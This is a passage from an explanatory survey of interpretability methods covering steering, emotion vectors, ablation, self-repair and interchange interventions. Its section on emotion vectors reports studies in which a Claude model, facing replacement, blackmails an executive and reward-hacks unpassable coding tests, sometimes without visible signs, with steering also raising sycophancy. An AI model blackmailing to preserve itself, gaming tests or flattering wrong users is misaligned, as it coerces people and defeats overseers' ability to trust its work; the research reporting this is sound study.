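Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that when they suppressed three related Qwen features together, the model sometimes wrote meaningless codes where the content of its answer should be. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, including 4 of the 12 recipes. With random directions that distorted the model's state by the same amount, it happened in 6 of 2,400, so the size of the distortion could not explain the codes. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary to about 65% of normal, so comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one makes the feature's own effect look larger than it is.

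A dose curve plots the effect of steering against its strength in both directions. If a feature promotes a behaviour, weak positive steering should increase that behaviour slightly, and negative steering should reduce it. A single test with strong steering can't show whether the behaviour grew steadily or appeared suddenly as the text became incoherent.

Researchers also need to check that steered text is still coherent. Common automatic checks, which look for very short outputs or a word repeated many times in a row, are too lenient. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, these checks flagged nothing even though the model repeated phrases so often that its vocabulary variety fell to a third of normal. The probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text can also be misleading, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a real change of style. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen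 recommend measuring vocabulary variety at every steering strength and comparing it with that of unsteered text on the same prompts.

Finally, the person or model judging the text should not know what the experimenter hopes to find. Tan and colleagues hide which of the three texts was steered, but their judge has to know the concept to rate its relevance. A judge who knows the label may find a connection that nobody else would notice. In one check, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen avoided this by not telling two labellers the original label when asking them to describe steered and unsteered samples. Both described the steered text as applying philosophical contemplation to any topic, and neither of the labellers who saw unsteered text did.

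Judges can also miss real effects. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a feature labelled "training", and the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. *AxBench*'s judge gave the answer no points for the concept.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The strongest evidence that a representation's natural activity can predict its effects comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and more capable model than the one in the bridge experiment. They started with 171 words for emotions, rather than searching an SAE for features, and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word in which a character feels that emotion. They then computed an "emotion vector" for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over its stories, subtracting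 the average across all emotions, and removing the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors responded to meaning, not just emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active in later layers for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for one of 1,000, although the rest of the message was identical.

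#### Predicting preferences

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pair, presented in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing that activity.

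Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with an activity's Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Like a probe's accuracy, these figures are only correlational. The researchers then divided the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector to the activations on the words describing one group, leaving the other group unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons against an equally rated one would win about 77% of them after steering with "blissful" and about 15% after steering with "hostile".

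They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Each vector's correlation without steering predicted the size and direction of its steering effect (r = 0.85). Jedryszek and Crook's features did not show this kind of agreement. The researchers also read each choice directly from the model's scores for the tokens "A" and "B", which avoids two problems with judging steered text, namely that the text can become incoherent and that the judge can be influenced.

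The result is limited partly because the 35 vectors are not independent tests. Emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so a single direction for pleasantness could account for much of the agreement. The push was also large, at half the average length of the model's activations in each of several layers. One push of that size, at right angles to a typical activation, would turn it by about 27 degrees. Finally, the emotion vectors' labels were fixed before the vectors existed, so their success is weak evidence about labels that someone writes for an SAE feature after it is found.

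#### Blackmail and cheating on tests

Sofroniew and colleagues used much weaker steering to study harmful behaviour. In one test, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version often recognised the scenario as a test and so rarely resorted to blackmail.

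| Steering, at 5% of average activation length | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

In runs without steering, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail. This suggests that the vector contributes to the model's ordinary behaviour, though there were only six versions, and other differences between them could explain the pattern.

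The researchers found a similar effect on reward hacking, in which a model passes a programming test by a trick instead of solving the problem. They tested this on seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1, measured as a fraction of average activation length, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In one example with "desperate" turned up, the model cheated without any visible sign of emotion in its writing, so a reader would not have detected the vector's influence.

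Vectors for other emotions, steered over the same range of strengths, were a partial control. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the increase from "desperate" was not a general effect of steering the model or of making it more negative. But few people would have predicted from the labels alone that "sad" would reduce blackmail, or that turning down "nervous" would increase it.

The effect of steering with "angry" at different strengths was even less predictable. Blackmail peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined, because at 0.1 the model revealed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage. A researcher who tested only the higher strength and counted only blackmail might have concluded that anger makes the model safer.

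The vectors also had side effects on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Turning up "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased it, even though turning up "calm" also prevented blackmail and reduced cheating. Turning the three vectors down made the model harsher. With "loving" turned up, the model encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future, whereas the unsteered model politely disagreed.

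## What does removing a feature show, and what should take its place?

Steering tests what a representation does when a researcher adds it. To find out whether a model relies on the representation for ordinary inputs, researchers usually remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. The later layers compute with whatever numbers they receive, so ablation always replaces the old value with a new one. The same component can look essential or irrelevant depending on the new value.

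### What researchers put in the gap

Let a(x) be the value that a component computes on an input x. The component might be an SAE feature, a direction, an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) or a whole layer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacements for a(x) and proposes a new one, optimal ablation.

| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Information left about x |
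|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | None |
| Mean ablation | The average of a(x′) over a dataset | Only what the whole dataset has in common |
| Resample ablation | a(x′) for another input x′, chosen at random | None beyond what the dataset has in common, but specific information about x′ |
| Added noise | a(x) + ε, where ε is random | Some, and less as the noise grows |
| Optimal ablation | The constant a* that does the least damage | Only what the whole dataset has in common |

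To define a*, write M(x) for the model's normal output, M(x, a) for its output with the component fixed at a, and L for a measure of how far apart two outputs are. Then

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the dataset

No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it in small steps that reduce the error, much like training a network.

The result also depends on the dataset used to compute the average activation. If every prompt in it asks for a person's name, the average can still give the later layers the information that the answer is a name, and only the information about which name is lost. Using an average over general text would remove both.

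Researchers can narrow the test further by taking the replacement from a matched prompt, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations from one prompt to the other reveals components that distinguish the two leaders. It doesn't reveal components that encode that the answer should be a country, because those components have the same activations on both prompts. Zero ablation would disrupt both kinds of component without showing which information mattered.

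### Two components that mislead in opposite ways

Suppose a component's output a is about 10 on every input, and a later unit computes ReLU(a − 8), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The later unit normally outputs about 2. Zero ablation sets a to 0, which changes the later unit's output to ReLU(−8) = 0 and makes the component look important. Mean ablation replaces a with its average, also about 10, so the output stays at about 2 and the component looks irrelevant.

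Both results are correct, but they support different claims. The later unit needs a value of about 10 to work normally, so deleting the component would require making up for it elsewhere. But the component carries almost no information about the input, because it hardly varies. Testing whether the model uses information about the input at this place requires mean ablation or resampling.

Suppose instead that a component's output a is either 0 or 20, equally often, and the later unit computes max(0, 1 − |a − 10|/5). This unit responds only to values between 5 and 15, so it outputs 0 on every real input. Mean ablation replaces a with its mean, 10, a value it never takes, and the later unit then outputs 1, its maximum. A researcher could mistake this response for evidence that the component matters, even though no real input produces it. Resampling replaces a with 0 or 20, so the later unit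 still outputs 0.

| Replacement | Component always near 10 | Component at 0 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Resample | About 2 | 0 |
| Noise, three times the component's own spread | About 2 | Above 0 about one time in eight |
| Optimal | 2 | 0 |

The value 10 in the second example is an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. Optimal ablation avoids the false response here, but it doesn't guarantee a natural value, because it avoids unnatural values only when they make the output worse. Any constant below 5 or above 15 gives zero error in this example, including −1,000.

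### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can damage the output. In deletion, the later layers lose information they needed about x. In spoofing, the new value gives them false information, so they process x as if it were a different input or receive a contradictory mixture not seen in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed.

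The toy network from the first section, where y = 2·h₁ − 1 and h₁ equals the concept c, shows how to separate the two. Suppose c is 0 or 1 equally often and damage is measured by squared error. Mean ablation sets h₁ to 0.5, so y is always 0 and the error is always 1. Resampling gives h₁ the right value half the time, for an error of 0, and the wrong value the other half, for an error of 2² = 4, so its average error is 2. No constant can bring the average error below 1, so half of the damage from resampling comes from losing c and the other half from supplying a wrong value for it.

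Resampling always does at least as much damage as optimal ablation, because it amounts to choosing a constant at random on each run, and the average error over many constants can't be lower than the error of the best one. Any damage a method does beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured the size of the difference in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and each MLP layer by several methods. To make a matched prompt, they replaced the names with other random names.

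| Method | Agreement with matched-prompt ranking | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

The middle column is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if two methods ranked the components' importance identically. The last column is for the median component. By Li and Janson's reasoning, about 89% of the typical damage from zero ablation was spoofing. Zero ablation also agreed least with the matched prompts, so it changes which components look important as well as how important they look. But matched prompts are an imperfect standard, because they keep some information about the original input and can mislead the later layers.

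The choice of replacement also affects how precisely researchers can locate a computation. Li and Janson destroyed the information about the subject of a factual prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower, in the larger GPT-2 XL. They then restored parts of the model one group at a time and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. When they destroyed the subject with an optimal constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. The contrast was much weaker when they used added noise, with the best group recovering 20.2% and the middle groups 7.0%.

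The choice of replacement can even change how good a whole explanation looks. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour, and researchers test it by ablating everything outside it. With the older ablation methods, Li and Janson's search algorithm found circuits for the name task that were smaller than a hand-made one and had 84% to 85% less error. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. The hand-made circuit had looked poor mainly because of what researchers used to replace everything outside it.

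### When zero means "off"

Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature. Most features are inactive on any one token, so the later layers regularly process states in which a given feature is absent. Ablating the feature means clamping it at zero, which changes nothing wherever it was already inactive. An attention head has no such off value, because it outputs a list of numbers that can be positive or negative, and nothing in training makes a list of zeros mean "no information". If a head's output always includes some fixed component, the later layers may depend on it, as in the example of the component that always outputs about 10. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero.

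Even for an SAE feature, setting the activation to zero can produce an unusual combination of active features. For example, if we remove only the Golden Gate Bridge feature when the text mentions the bridge, the related features for landmarks and the word "bridge" stay active. That combination may not correspond to any ordinary text.

The bigger difficulty is that the SAE's error term may still contain information about the concept after the feature is ablated, but discarding the error may itself change the output. Researchers should therefore compare the ablated run with one that treats the error in the same way but leaves the feature on.

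Other features can also represent the concept. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small at the last token of prompts from the name task and found features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of them lowered the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7. This preference, which normally averaged 3.73, is a logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the correct name and the repeated one as the next token. But removing fifteen name features at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

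Those fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, while the full SAE accounted for 99.7%. The SAE's error term was therefore small, and most of the surviving information was probably in other features, unless later attention heads copied the name from the prompt again. Either way, the name features contributed to the answer but weren't necessary for it. Munigety also found that the features most selective for one name tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56), so researchers who choose features by selectivity may miss those with the largest effects.

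### How resampling and matched prompts became standard

Current practice draws heavily on causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed in 2022. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues use this approach to measure how well a hypothesis accounts for the information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it.

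The procedure works backwards from the output. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researcher replaces its activation with one from any random input. If, under the hypothesis, the component matters only because it carries a certain fact, the replacement comes from a random input for which that fact is the same. The researcher then checks how much of its performance the model keeps with all the replacements in place.

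Suppose the toy network's input is a sentence, and c records whether it mentions a bridge. One hypothesis is that the network uses h₁ only for the value of c and doesn't use h₂ at all. To test this, a researcher replaces h₁ with its value from another sentence with the same c, and h₂ with its value from any sentence. The output never changes, so the hypothesis passes. To test the claim that h₁ is irrelevant, the researcher would instead replace h₁ with its value from a random sentence. If half of the sentences mention a bridge, the output would be wrong half of the time.

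Causal scrubbing can also expose redundancy, because it makes many replacements at once. In the OR-gate version of the toy network, the hypothesis that neither hidden number matters would fail, because the researcher would replace both. But passing the test means little unless the hypothesis allows many replacements. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows none, so it passes without explaining anything.

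#### Noise compared with swapped words

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of corruption affects the results. They destroyed the key information in a prompt either by adding strong random noise to the embeddings of the key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". After each kind of corruption, they restored activations from the original run in single components or groups of layers and recorded which restorations brought back the right answer.

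In a search for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which nearly disappeared with swapped words. Across different settings, the peak with noise was two to five times as high. In some arithmetic tasks, however, swapped numbers gave the sharper result. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different sets of attention heads.

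Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms as well as hiding the key word, and the name task gives some evidence for this. Heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on that name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads kept this pattern and moved their attention to the newly correct name. With noise, the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

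Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally keep the name movers from copying the repeated name. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Noise had evidently damaged something else the name movers depend on.

They recommend swapping words wherever a suitable match exists, and measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. The probability measure missed an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the correct name's score, because the name's average probability after a swap was already only 0.03 and had almost no room to fall, whereas a logit difference can fall without limit.

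Heimersheim and Nanda also favour prompts that differ in one respect, partly because using them disturbs the model less than zero or mean ablation, as Chan and colleagues had pointed out. They advise researchers to use narrow differences when searching for relevant components, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit, to test every part of the hypothesis. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for studying models that score other models' answers, still warns that patching can create off-distribution activations, "especially zero ablation".

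#### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Replacing an activation with one from a real input reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Suppose a network's natural states, written as two numbers, fill a circle of radius r around the point (0, 0). The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% beyond the edge, even though both numbers came from natural states.

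Resample ablation does the same when it combines one component's value from one sentence with everything else from another. Grant and colleagues also measured real interventions, including patches along a difference-in-means direction and SAE reconstructions. In each case, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from one another.

This is harmless if the change lies along directions that don't affect the rest of the network, like h₂ in the toy network. It can mislead if the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues stress that whether the change matters depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output can still affect conclusions about the layers in between.

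### When removing an important part changes little

False information can make an unimportant component look important. The opposite error is also common, because the rest of the network can make up for what the researcher removed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured a layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its output adds to the top answer's score with every later layer held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers recompute. They took replacements from 15 other prompts because the result varied a lot between replacements.

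In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt the later layers. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

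At 70% compensation, a layer that contributes 1.0 to the score appears to contribute 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this is still large enough to notice. However, a component with a smaller contribution could easily fall below a researcher's threshold.

#### Backup and cancellation

A drop of 0.3 where one expects 1.0 can arise in two ways, which have different implications. Suppose an early component contributes 1.0 to the right answer's score:

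- With a backup, a later component normally contributes nothing. When the early one disappears, it contributes 0.7.
- With cancellation, a later component normally contributes −0.7 in response to the early one. When the early one disappears, so does the −0.7.

If the later component is a backup, ablation understates what the early component normally does. If the later component normally cancels part of the early one's effect, the pair only ever added 0.3, so the ablation correctly measures the early component's net effect. The total effect can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to compare the later component's own contribution before and after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found both patterns. Other attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations, and weaker cancellation by MLP layers accounted for more of it after late ones.

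Cancellation between neighbouring layers also occurs when nobody has removed anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found it in five of seven families of open models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They measured the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). In these five families, it averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers, whereas layers further apart did not tend to oppose each other.

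Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer counteract it more strongly. When the contribution was removed entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction, which resembles a backup. However, removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how the next layer responds to a small change δ along different directions. If it adds λδ, the stream afterwards contains (1 + λ)δ. Among the directions that made up most of a layer's contribution, λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. At λ = −1, the next layer cancels the change completely. A probe placed between the two layers could still read the information, but only the second layer can use it. If that layer only cancels the information, ablating the information will have almost no effect on the answer. They suggest that this cancellation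 may also be one reason steering often requires such extreme strengths, though they didn't test this.

#### A repair that no component performs

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation across ordinary text and in several families of models, removing single attention heads instead of whole layers. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

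If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that later heads and MLP layers did nearly all of the repairing. But part of it came from a rescaling step called LayerNorm, which divides the final state by a number proportional to its length before the model computes its token scores. Removing a head usually shortens the state. The model then divides by a smaller number, which raises all the remaining contributions. With S as the divisor before the ablation and S′ as the divisor after it,

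change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, the right answer's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component's output has changed.

The replacement value affects this too. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small Pythia model, looking at the tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resampling, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that LayerNorm accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, but they treat this as a rough indication because the measurements are noisy.

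Much of the rest came from a few neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the single most active of these neurons made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Researchers can't simply switch off a fixed set of repair neurons, because in the small Pythia model the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, and no single one was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

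It is still unclear why models compensate for removed components. One early explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as the sole cause, because their model compensated despite being trained without it. Rushing and Nanda consider another possibility, that each layer refines a draft answer by making whatever changes are still needed. In the name task, certain backup heads copy the name when a researcher removes the name movers. The same heads sometimes copy names in more general text even when nothing has been removed, so they don't seem to serve only as backups. If earlier heads normally produce a signal that the task is done, removing them also removes that signal, and a later head does the task instead. This explanation doesn't fit every case, because some basic heads don't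 seem to have any backup.

### Restoring a part instead of removing it

A researcher can also start from a run in which the behaviour has failed and restore one component's normal activation. This tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, whereas removal tests whether it is necessary, so the two methods often give different results.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace" and raises the score for "Prize". Removing the head's output, the neuron's output or the information about either word makes the model fail, so researchers can find every part of the circuit this way.

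Now the researcher starts with two random words and restores one part at a time from the run on "Nobel Peace". Restoring the head's output has no effect, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because the neuron computed that output in a run where everything before it was intact. Restoration therefore finds only the last step, even though the head is also needed.

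When a model has redundant parts, restoring a part's output is a more sensitive test than removing it. In GPT-2 small, Munigety copied the output of a single name mover from a prompt with one pair of names into a prompt with another pair. This one head scored 1.02 on a scale where 1 means the model's preference has moved all the way to the original answer. Removing a name mover has a smaller effect than one might expect from this score, because the backup heads compensate. If a component restores the behaviour on its own but removing it does little, it probably has a backup or a duplicate.

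### How researchers correct for compensation

The simplest precaution is to report direct and total effects together. If a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, something later in the network is compensating for its removal or cancelling its effect. Direct effects can't replace ablation, though, because a component in an early layer may work entirely by supplying information to later layers. In McGrath and colleagues' model, removing early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were almost zero.

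Rushing and Nanda recommend that researchers either avoid zero ablation or hold the LayerNorm divisor at its original value during the ablation, which removes the repair that comes from rescaling. They also suggest path patching, in which a researcher changes only what one later component receives from the ablated one. This can show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head, and it stops backup components elsewhere from reacting to the ablation. The result describes only that connection, not everything the ablated component does.

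Partial compensation is often tolerable when finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even when compensation removes most of their measured effect. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components, especially if some have better backups than others.

To test for redundant copies directly, a researcher has to remove several components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Nobody can test every group in a large model, so researchers first need a hypothesis about which components do the same job.

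## How can swapping a representation between two inputs test its role?

Ablation can show that a model needs a component, but not what information the component supplies. An interchange intervention tests a specific claim about that information. It is a form of activation patching in which a hypothesis predicts the new output before the researcher makes the swap. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down a causal model of the task, which is a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones.
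2. Pick an intermediate variable and guess which of the network's activations hold its value.
3. Run the network on a source input and save those activations.
4. Run it on a target input, replacing the same activations with the saved ones.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model and check that the two outputs agree.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result of the swap as the output for the target input when the chosen variables are set to the values they would take on the source input.

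### A swap worked by hand

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that it works in two steps:

S = a + b

y = S + c

The researcher thinks that one hidden unit holds S, the sum of the first two numbers. The target input is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source input is (2, 6, 1), with the answer 9. In the causal model, replacing the target's S of 3 with the source's S of 8 gives 8 + 3 = 11. This differs from both original answers, so the network can't produce it by keeping the target's answer or copying the source's.

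The unit might hold something else, with the rest of the network supplying the remaining terms. Each possibility gives a different output after the swap:

| What the unit supplies | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 |
| a | 7 |
| b | 10 |
| c | 4 |
| a + b | 11 |
| b + c | 8 |
| a + c | 5 |
| a + b + c | 9 |

Seven of the eight possibilities change the output, so observing a change would rule out only one of them, while observing the predicted output of 11 would rule out seven. Researchers use the same logic on language models, for example by replacing a representation of Texas with one of California and checking whether the model outputs California's capital.

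One pair of inputs can match by luck. If both inputs had the same b, a unit holding only a would pass the test for a + b. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = pairs on which the network's output matches the causal model's / all pairs tested

If 870 of 1,000 swaps give the answer the causal model predicts, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 87%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, treats IIA as a graded measure of how well a causal model describes a network. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the match between the two on the pairs tested but doesn't prove that the match is exact.

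A score also needs a baseline. If a, b and c are random digits, a unit that holds only a passes on 10% of pairs. A unit that the output ignores passes on the 6.7% of pairs where both inputs happen to have the same a + b. The baseline can be much higher in practice. For the name task in GPT-2 small, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that making no change scores 33.3% for the position of the repeated name and 100% for its identity. The second baseline is 100% because swapping the identity isn't supposed to change the answer.

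### When two natural values don't belong together

Both values in the example come from real inputs, so each has an ordinary size. But their combination may be unnatural, as with resample ablation. If the network's normal inputs all have totals below 10, none of them combines an S of 8 with a c of 3.

Grant and colleagues found that swaps along learned directions also produce unnatural states, even when the outputs match the predictions. They partly corrected this by penalizing swapped states that were far from natural ones while learning the directions. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty made the states more natural without lowering the accuracy, which suggests that the swaps in that model had not succeeded because of the unnatural part.

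### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It specifies when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated network. Let τ translate the network's states into values of the causal model's variables, and let ω translate each intervention i on the network into one on the causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

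τ(network's state after i) = causal model's state after ω(i)

In the example, i replaces the hidden unit's value and ω(i) replaces S. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the causal model. An interchange intervention checks whether the two answers match for one pair of inputs.

The strictest version of the theory gives each variable its own group of units, but trained networks rarely have this structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a small network that had learned to detect whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. An obvious causal model compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work had found no groups of units that corresponded to the two intermediate results,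 but the researchers found representations of both after rotating the activation space.

### Learning the directions to swap

A different version of the adding network shows why rotation helps. Suppose its two hidden units mix S and c:

h₁ = 0.6·S + 0.8·c

h₂ = 0.8·S − 0.6·c

y = 1.4·h₁ + 0.2·h₂

The output is still S + c. The state is (4.2, 0.6) for the target input and (5.6, 5.8) for the source input. Swapping only h₁ gives an output of 7.96, and swapping only h₂ gives 7.04, so neither unit holds the partial sum. But the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) does, because h·v = S on every input. To swap only what lies along v, the researcher computes

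new h = h_target + ((h_source − h_target)·v)·v

This moves the target state five units along v, to (7.2, 4.6), and the output becomes 11 as predicted.

In a real network, nobody knows v in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The method multiplies the activation h by a matrix R that rotates the space, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

new h = R⁻¹·[(I − D)·R·h_target + D·R·h_source]

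Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix with ones on the diagonal for the k chosen coordinates and zeros everywhere else. The researcher chooses k, and gradient descent adjusts R to minimise

loss = −(1/N)·Σ log p(predicted output | target input, new h)

where the sum runs over N training pairs and the predicted output comes from the causal model. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

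DAS searches for whatever directions produce the desired outputs, so it can find directions that force the output instead of ones that normally hold the variable. It may even find a direction that works through a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined this problem in CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks that scores how strongly a swap changes the output. At every model size, the median score for DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times the score for swapping the entire activation. Swapping the entire activation also swaps everything in the DAS subspace, so training had probably found directions with an unusually strong effect on the output.

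CausalGym also has a control task with arbitrary labels. When the control score was subtracted from the main score, DAS did no better than swapping the whole representation at seven of the nine model sizes.

### Separating one attribute from another

A model's representation of a city includes its country, continent and main language. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one of these attributes without changing the others. If a researcher takes the part of Tokyo's representation that encodes its country and swaps it into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Swapping the whole activation would also change the language, so it would fail the test.

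*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes RAVEL's questions about cities. In another task, the model adds two-digit numbers, and the variable is whether the units digits produce a carry. For 13 + 25 there is no carry, and the answer is 38. After a swap that brings in the carry from 17 + 26, the model should answer 48.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the benchmark's original results and those of a later competition. The table gives IIA for Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers. "Order" is the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question.

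| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Order | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected single entries of the activation | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 53 | 37 |
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 | not tested | 53 |
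| DAS with a small non-linear network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | not tested |

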